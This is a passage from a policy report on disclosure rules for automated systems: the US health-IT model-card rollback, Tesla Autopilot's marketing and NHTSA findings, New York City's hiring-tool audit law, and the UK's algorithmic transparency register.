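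Officials also argued that the burden was unfair. Michael Lipinski, an ONC official, told an advisory committee that companies outside the certification programme sell similar tools and never had to produce cards, according to Healthcare Dive. He was right that the burden was uneven, but that could equally justify extending the requirement to other companies. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, accused the agency of lowering standards to those of the least regulated companies. ONC's certification powers do not cover companies outside the programme, so in practice it could make the rules equal only by removing them.

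### Who read the cards

ONC believed that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, according to passages that the California Department of Justice quotes from the proposed rule. The agency had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited one, and no published research showing that the cards helped health organisations evaluate AI or use it well.

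Most commenters opposed the change, and some replied that ONC was looking for the wrong readers. A nurse with an alert on the screen has to decide whether to see the patient, and won't stop to read about training data. The people who need the card are those who decide whether the hospital should buy the tool, switch it on, or keep it. AMIA said transparency mainly helps the committees that make those decisions, which can then advise clinicians on when to trust a tool. Its members reported that health systems request and review model cards when they consider adopting AI.

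HTI-1 fits this description better than it fits ONC's. The rule required access for a limited set of users, which suits a committee of specialists but would make little sense for a document meant for every nurse on a ward. ONC's evidence about busy clinicians may well be correct, but it mostly shows that a bedside screen is a poor place for the information.

The search for evidence was also weak. Hospital committees have no reason to publish that they read the cards, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to whether they do. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring ONC had relied on. ONC had much better data for another requirement, on reconciling patients' records. It cited reports from three large developers, one of which showed that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Those reports covered 2024, before the deadline for the cards. Similar counts for 2025,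 showing how often each hospital opened its cards and who opened them, would have done much to settle the argument.

The other side's evidence shows that people wanted the information, which is different from showing that they used it.

| Evidence | What it found | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's inquiry into hospitals, opened in 2022 | Many hospitals relied on developers' assurances that tools were unbiased and had little insight into the models | The inquiry began before HTI-1, so it shows a need for information but not use of the cards |
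| Coalition for Health AI survey, March 2025 | About 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important | The respondents belonged to a group that promotes model cards |
| American Medical Association survey, published February 2025 | 78 per cent of physicians said information on how an AI's performance is monitored would be useful | Physicians rated information they might receive, not cards they had read |
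| Coalition for Health AI model cards, 2025 | 36 health systems received the coalition's own cards | The number shows how far the cards spread, not what readers did with them |

The California letter reports the inquiry and the coalition's figures, and AMIA reports the physicians' survey. AMIA's physician members also said they would distrust a tool whose training they could not examine, even if they seldom looked. A document can therefore have some effect even if no one opens it, because its existence makes the developer answerable for what it contains, but physicians' trust would be misplaced if nobody ever checked.

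Better evidence of use comes from *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a handbook on AI governance for academic medical centres. It requires the source attributes for any new clinical tool a centre considers, including tools the centre builds itself. It also reports that several major centres adopted the model card as their own format. In this case the rule changed a procedure, although the handbook describes large, well-staffed institutions, which were the most likely to use the cards.

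The commenters were therefore probably right about who read the cards, but they did not show that a card had led a hospital to reject, adjust or switch off a tool. The earlier study of FactSheets in a health-care organisation did not show this either. One year was too short for much evidence of this kind to emerge, which was AMIA's main objection. The California letter argued that if readers found the cards difficult, ONC should improve them. AMIA suggested collecting the cards in a central or public repository, where hospitals could compare tools. Either change would have addressed the complaint about busy clinicians, and a repository might have shown who was reading the cards.

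Opposition alone did not decide what ONC kept. The agency also wanted to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but dropped the plan after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that supports the final rule. Small and rural hospitals had warned that they lacked the bargaining power to get security features written into contracts. Gayed sees in this decision the principle that government should keep requirements a buyer cannot easily verify. But a small hospital can't easily verify a model's training data either, so the principle would seem to favour keeping the cards.

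### Whether other rules fill the gap

ONC's argument about overlap assumes that hospitals can get similar protection elsewhere. The non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. But the developer has the information hospitals need to do this, and the California Department of Justice argues that they will find it harder to comply without model cards. The source attributes covered these same characteristics, so the two rules complemented each other more than they overlapped.

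The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many decision-support tools in health records do not count as devices. According to AMIA, the agency's 2026 guidance narrowed its oversight further. When the FDA authorises a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, and several studies have checked what the public can learn from these summaries.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, with points for reporting details such as the training data, the people in it and the results. The average score was 3.3, or about 19 per cent. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued guidelines on good practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. *A scoping review of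 reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices and found that only 3.6 per cent of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and about four-fifths omitted their age.

European documents are not much better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent. The largest gaps concerned training data, ethical questions and the limits on where a product should be used.

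These percentages come from different lists of questions, so they do not show that European products are more transparent than American ones. They also cover only public documents, so the regulator may still have carefully reviewed a product that scored low. But the studies suggest that a hospital could not count on finding in the FDA's files the information that the model card contained. Most summaries give almost no information about whether the patients in the tests resembled the hospital's own, which was the question that mattered most at Michigan.

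### What hospitals must now arrange themselves

Developers may keep supplying cards voluntarily. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to do so, but gives no source. The promise is plausible because Epic has already built the displays and many of its customers want them. But developers could remove information from voluntary cards without breaking any rule, and AMIA warns that they could charge extra for functions they no longer have to include.

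A hospital can also write the requirement into its contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for the 31 attributes in every purchase agreement and again with each model update, and keeping local records of how often staff override alerts. The list is still useful here, and a hospital can improve on it by asking for every input and at least one outside test.

Some hospitals already do their own testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those got models from the company that supplied their health records. Among hospitals with models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Local tests can reveal more than a card, as when Michigan discovered the weakness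 of the sepsis alert from its own records. But hospitals with more money were more likely to run them, and those that cannot afford the tests often have too little bargaining power to insist on the documents.

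## Tesla's Autopilot: what the manual said and what drivers were led to expect

Tesla's owner's manual, on-screen messages, advertisements and the name "Autopilot" gave conflicting accounts of what its driver-assistance system was for. A hospital can ask a committee to study a prediction tool before nurses see its alerts, but a car buyer learns what the software is for from sources like these and may never open the manual.

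Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car industry classes this as Level 2 automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes but a person must supervise it constantly. Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 package for city streets, which it called "Full Self-Driving Capability" for years and now calls "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

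### Two accounts of the same product

Tesla clearly stated the intended use of basic Autosteer in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The feature is for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, and the driver must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and step in when necessary. The owner's manual gave similar instructions.

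Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. From May 2021 its website described the system as designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage was staged. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

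In its defense, Tesla told the California regulator that it had disclosed the need for supervision many times and that the word "capability" referred to the future, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). But a buyer who saw only the video or the website had no reason to think the human driver was essential. EU law counts promotional material as evidence of a system's intended purpose, and an assessor elsewhere has good reason to do the same.

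### How the car checked for attention

Before the recall in December 2023, a driver usually switched on both features by pulling a stalk twice. Sensors then measured small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that someone was holding it. If they detected none, the car showed a message on the screen and then, if the driver did not respond, sounded an alert. A driver who kept ignoring the alerts could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Some newer cars also had a camera facing the driver.

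A hand on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The steering design also meant that a driver could switch off Autosteer without noticing. Turning the wheel firmly enough switched it off but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer kept its lane.

The car prevented drivers from starting Autosteer in some conditions, but it did not restrict them to controlled-access highways, the limit Tesla had stated. They could also use it on roads with junctions and traffic lights.

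### The federal investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016. Hawkins reports in *Tesla knew drivers were going to turn on Autopilot* that Tesla had expected drivers to misuse the system and had tested how they might do so. This is foreseeable misuse, which a maker does not intend but can reasonably expect. NHTSA noted that Autopilot required the driver's full attention and that Tesla had added the strike-out rule. It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a pattern of defects.

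In August 2021 the agency opened a new investigation into 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had found that many drivers in crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds. Investigators also wrote that a driver's misuse of the system did not rule out a defect.

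They eventually reviewed 956 crashes. For 446 of them, they studied video, data recorders and vehicle logs in detail. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. They set aside 489 of the 956, for instance because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

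| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators judged whether drivers had been paying attention by estimating when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. They could do this for 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers about 134 metres in five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the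 crash.

The investigation's most useful finding is that these drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for attention. They still failed to react, so the monitoring was inadequate and the agency could not blame the drivers alone.

Investigators also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. In the other systems they tested, drivers could adjust the steering and lane-keeping would then resume on its own. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other makers also tended to use more modest names, with words such as "assist". NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use so freely. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

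The study does not show that Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving, because it covered only crashes, and inattentive people also crash cars that have no such system. Investigators also could not measure how much the name contributed. They had good evidence that drivers were not watching the road, but their explanation for this, including the role of the name, rests more on expert judgement.

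### The recall and the doubts about it

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall of 2,031,220 cars. It acknowledged that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. Tesla sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update had reached 2,007,492 cars (98.8 per cent) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

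An update can reach nearly every car without solving the problem. The table below compares what Tesla asked of drivers with what the cars enforced, using the description of the changes in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| What Tesla asked | What the car did before the recall | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay constant attention, with hands on the wheel | Checked for force on the wheel and withdrew Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver kept ignoring alerts | More checks just after activation, larger alerts on two models, and a one-week suspension for repeated inattention |
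| Use basic Autosteer on controlled-access highways | Let drivers switch it on elsewhere | Stricter checks when approaching traffic lights and signs on other roads, but no general block |
| Notice when the system is off | Could switch off Autosteer and leave cruise control on | An optional setting that switches off both |
| Avoid slippery roads | Could keep steering until it lost grip | Nothing in the recall; a separate update later |

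The suspension is a stronger penalty than losing Autopilot for one drive, but it comes only after three or five forced shut-offs for inattention, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, covering all three types, although none had a reported injury. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The optional setting for switching off both features was disabled by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving.

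Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The evidence supports part of this criticism, since Tesla left drivers free to use the system on roads it was not meant for. But an assessor cannot tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how far people drove with and without the update. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

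### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). Autopilot's stated limits excluded roads with intersections, but the car did not prevent McGee from using it on one.

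In its defence, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. Its lawyers said he had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla also argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. McGee testified that he alone was responsible for watching the road and braking. He used Autopilot heavily but had never asked Tesla for further instructions.

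The victims' lawyers then asked McGee whether he would have reached for the phone in any car other than a Tesla on Autopilot. "I don't believe so," he replied, according to Value the Markets' *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*. A driver's account, six years later, of what he would have done is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what NHTSA found in the crash data. McGee's two answers are compatible, since he knew the rule and still relied on the car when he took his eyes off the road.

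In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned McGee most of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, partly on the grounds that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to use Musk's past statements (Hawkins, *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

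Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

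NHTSA found that rival systems handled the driver's steering differently and generally had more modest names. This only partly answers the Chamber's argument, because the agency gathered the evidence from 2021 onwards and McGee's car was a 2019 model. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The case about the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV's delay may matter in law, but it did not make the names any clearer to buyers.

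After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous and said a reasonable person could believe the system did not require constant attention. Tesla had long compared it to an aeroplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

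Each side could cite a survey. In 2016 Tesla published a survey of 675 German owners and said 98 per cent understood what Autopilot could and could not do (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*). In the California case, Tesla's own poll suggested that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, an article highly critical of Tesla.

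The two results do not necessarily conflict, because owners have used the product and seen its warnings, while prospective buyers may know only its name. Prospective buyers matter more in a dispute about advertising. Neither survey measured whether people watch the road, and laboratory studies have found that people struggle to stay alert while supervising a reliable machine.

The DMV adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 but softened the proposed penalty. It did not immediately suspend either of Tesla's licences, and gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" in its marketing or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. In January 2026 it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. In February the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*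 (2026) confirmed that Tesla had complied.

Tesla also sued to overturn the finding, in a complaint dated 13 February. Tesla says the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe to drive without a human at the wheel. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla called the order "deeply flawed". The court appears not to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026.

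The DMV case changed Tesla's marketing faster than the manual's warnings changed drivers' habits, probably because the company risked losing sales. But the order covered advertising and did not require Tesla to monitor drivers more closely. The Full Self-Driving package also still needs human supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into the package that covers 2.88 million vehicles and includes cases of cars running red lights.

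Tesla has since come closer to delivering what it once advertised, but with a different vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. This does not make the earlier claims true of the cars people had already bought.

### What the safety figures show

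Tesla's broadest defence is that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot than without it. If Autopilot prevents many crashes, a few hundred avoidable ones might be acceptable, and stricter monitoring could do harm by discouraging people from using it.

The published figures cannot establish that Autopilot makes driving safer, because people use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile even without it. Suppose cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If drivers use Autopilot only on highways and split their other driving equally between the two kinds of road, Tesla would record one crash per 4 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without it. Driving with Autopilot would appear two and a half times as safe even though Autopilot had no effect.

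Tesla's crash count is also incomplete. The company learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and mostly only if an airbag or similar device goes off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in just 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. The agency also found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's automatic reports had missed.

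These flaws do not show that Autopilot is dangerous. A fair comparison would match the roads, weather, drivers and age of the cars, and might still favour Tesla. Assessors should be equally careful with individual crashes. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

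NHTSA's main finding would hold even if Autopilot prevented crashes overall, because a system that does so can still let drivers stop paying attention in a way its maker could have foreseen and reduced.

### Comparing the statements with the design

An assessor who read only Tesla's manual would have found an explicit and sensible statement of intended use. The DMV had to look at everything Tesla told the public to find the conflict. According to WardsAuto, it gave the judge examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media, along with user complaints. An assessor can review the public statements about any product in the same way, and should record the date and audience of each one, since someone who saw an advertisement may never see a correction in the manual.

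It also matters whether people saw Tesla's statements and warnings. Around the end of August 2026, Tesla asked a federal appeals court to break up class actions by buyers. It argued that nothing proved every buyer had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The same argument weakens Tesla's reliance on its warnings, because it would also have to show that drivers read and absorbed them. On-screen alerts are better evidence that drivers saw a warning than the manual is, since every driver who triggers an alert has a chance to see it.

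The assessor can then check what the product does when the user neglects each duty the maker assigns. When drivers ignored the highway limit, Autopilot still worked. An assessor can run this test with only a car and a safe place to drive it, without access to the software. The same kind of test would also have exposed the problem at the welfare office described earlier, where the manual required a caseworker's decision but the payment software proceeded without one.

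Finding out whether a stricter design changes drivers' behaviour requires the manufacturer's records. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures on miles driven with and without the recall update, and on the number of hands-on-wheel warnings drivers received. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first reply, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records only that the reply arrived and that no public version exists.

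## When disclosure depends on how much a human decides: New York hiring tools and UK government algorithms

A job applicant or benefit claimant may never find out that software scored them unless the organisation that used it tells them. New York City has required employers to disclose some hiring tools since July 2023, and in February 2024 the UK government told its departments to publish records of many of their algorithms. In both places the duty depends partly on how much a tool influences a decision, so whether the public learns of a tool can depend on the organisation's own account of what its staff decide.

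### What New York employers must publish

Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in 2021, restricts the use of "automated employment decision tools" to assess candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

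The bias audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. To get the ratios for a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selected, then divides each share by the highest one. In the department's example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex, such as Hispanic women.

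Under the four-fifths rule, US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

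A good ratio can also be misleading, because an audit may merge data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between a combined ratio and the ratio for each position. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. Each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the merged data has a ratio of 1.0, because the tool selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women overall.

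The notice must tell candidates which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and how to request another selection process. But the rule states that employers need not offer one, so a candidate who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision by describing it as a right to opt out.

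### How an employer can conclude that nothing is due

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the department's rule defines that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the proposed rule, objected that the definition was too narrow and could weaken the law.

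Suppose two employers use the same CV-scoring tool to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, a recruiter's rating of the CV 30 per cent and a questionnaire 30 per cent. Because the score outweighs each of the other two, this employer must have the tool audited and post the results. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each, and says that a recruiter makes every decision. It can conclude that the law does not apply, and its applicants will probably never hear of the tool.

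The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that screening also counts as an employment decision, so having a recruiter make the final hiring decision is not enough by itself. The second employer has a stronger case because it claims that the recruiter controls the screening as well.

That claim may not match how recruiters use the tool. If the software ranks 1,000 applicants by score and the recruiter reads only the first 200, the score alone has eliminated the other 800. The law would then apply to the tool, whatever the official weights. But an outsider could learn this only from the employer's records or its recruiters, and has no particular reason to ask about a tool that nobody has disclosed.

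### What 155 students found in 2023

The best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), covers the law's first months. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

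The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. It may also have emailed its notices or put its documents where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell compliance from breach.

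Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool.

The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which would tend to raise the share of employers found with an audit. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

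The published impact ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise this, because a low published ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while an employer that publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't use a tool.

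The documents were also of little use to applicants. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in their searches and often found nothing. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

The law changed how at least one employer hires. The employer told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, in order to comply. Human recruiters assess its New York applicants instead, though nobody has to publish those recruiters' selection rates.

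Wright and colleagues concede that the narrow definition may help by rewarding employers for relying less on software. But an applicant can then face the same tool at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one. Wright and colleagues would prefer a law that covers any system producing a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. This seems the better approach, because the narrow definition also rewards employers who only claim to rely less on software.

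### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.

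All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison shows that the city was bad at judging documents it could see, but it does not show how many employers without a published audit should have published one. The Cornell study could not show this either.

The city relied mostly on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working line might not have helped much, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who has received no notice is unlikely to know either.

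The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Because so few complaints reach it, the lack of evidence is not reassuring. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better complaint tracking and more help from the city's technology office. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, and a demonstration could show how much a recruiter decides.

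However, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported breaches. It also did not commit to investigating all 17 possible breaches. The improvements will mainly help the department deal with employers that have published something or been reported.

The rules appeared little changed by August 2026. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's main web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and answers. In May, Hoodline reported on a city bill to create an office that would take complaints online and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither measure changes the definition of a covered tool.

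### The UK's public record of government algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) applies to public bodies rather than private employers. The government introduced it as a pilot in November 2021, when its *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) described choosing which tools to include as a prominent challenge. Ministers made the standard mandatory for central government in February 2024.

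The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) currently requires departments to publish a record of any tool, in use or in a pilot, that deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect them. Significant influence includes meaningfully assisting or supplementing a decision, and a tool that only scores or sorts cases can qualify. This threshold is much lower than New York's. A score that counted for 30 per cent of a decision would probably be in scope, even if an official gave more weight to something else.

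The same technology can need a record in one job and not in another, as the policy's examples illustrate.

| Technology | Use that would need a record | Use that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper application forms for a public service | Digitising old documents for an archive |
| Large language model | Summarising consultation responses for officials who then decide | Summarising staff meetings |
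| Scoring model | Rating the risk of harm associated with a detainee | Estimating total demand for a service |
| Facial recognition | Checking a passport applicant against a photograph on file | Unlocking an employee's phone |

Text recognition is on the list because an applicant with unusual handwriting might be refused if the software misreads the form. A tool that rates how complex a case is and assigns a caseworker needs a record only if the department using it decides that this could affect the outcome. An official who uses a general-purpose assistant to summarise a claimant's letters could argue that the assistant only saves time and that the official makes the decision. As in New York, the organisation with the duty to disclose makes this judgement itself.

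A department fills in a two-tier template, with a short description for the general public followed by a more technical account. The fields cover the tool's purpose, the decisions people make with it, the training they need, how someone can appeal, and the risks. A department may withhold anything it could refuse to release under the Freedom of Information Act, for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The policy recommends marking such a field "EXEMPT" and giving a general reason, so that readers know something is missing. An applicant can't tell this when a New York employer discloses nothing.

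### The welfare tool as a UK record

If a UK department used the points-based welfare tool described earlier, it would need to publish a record of it. Suppose it did so in the first year, when caseworkers treated the score as advice. The entry on human decisions might read: "A caseworker looks at the file and decides whether to open a review."

The department would have to publish a record in both years, because the policy covers tools that assist decisions as well as tools that automate them. Under a definition like New York's, the department could have avoided disclosing the tool in the first year by giving the score no more weight than the caseworker's other evidence.

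To be adequate for a claimant, the record would have to explain how to appeal and what score counts against them. The department might withhold the cutoff of 70 to stop people from gaming the tool, a reason the policy allows, but that reason would hardly justify leaving out how to appeal.

The entry on human decisions would become false in the second year, when the software began to suspend payments without a caseworker. Under the scope policy, teams should update a record when they retire a tool, but the policy does not mention updating it when staff stop making the decision, although a claimant would care more about that change.

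To judge the record's effect, an assessor would need to know whether claimants had used it to appeal, or whether officials had changed the tool while answering the template's questions about risk.

### Gaps in the register and the government's position

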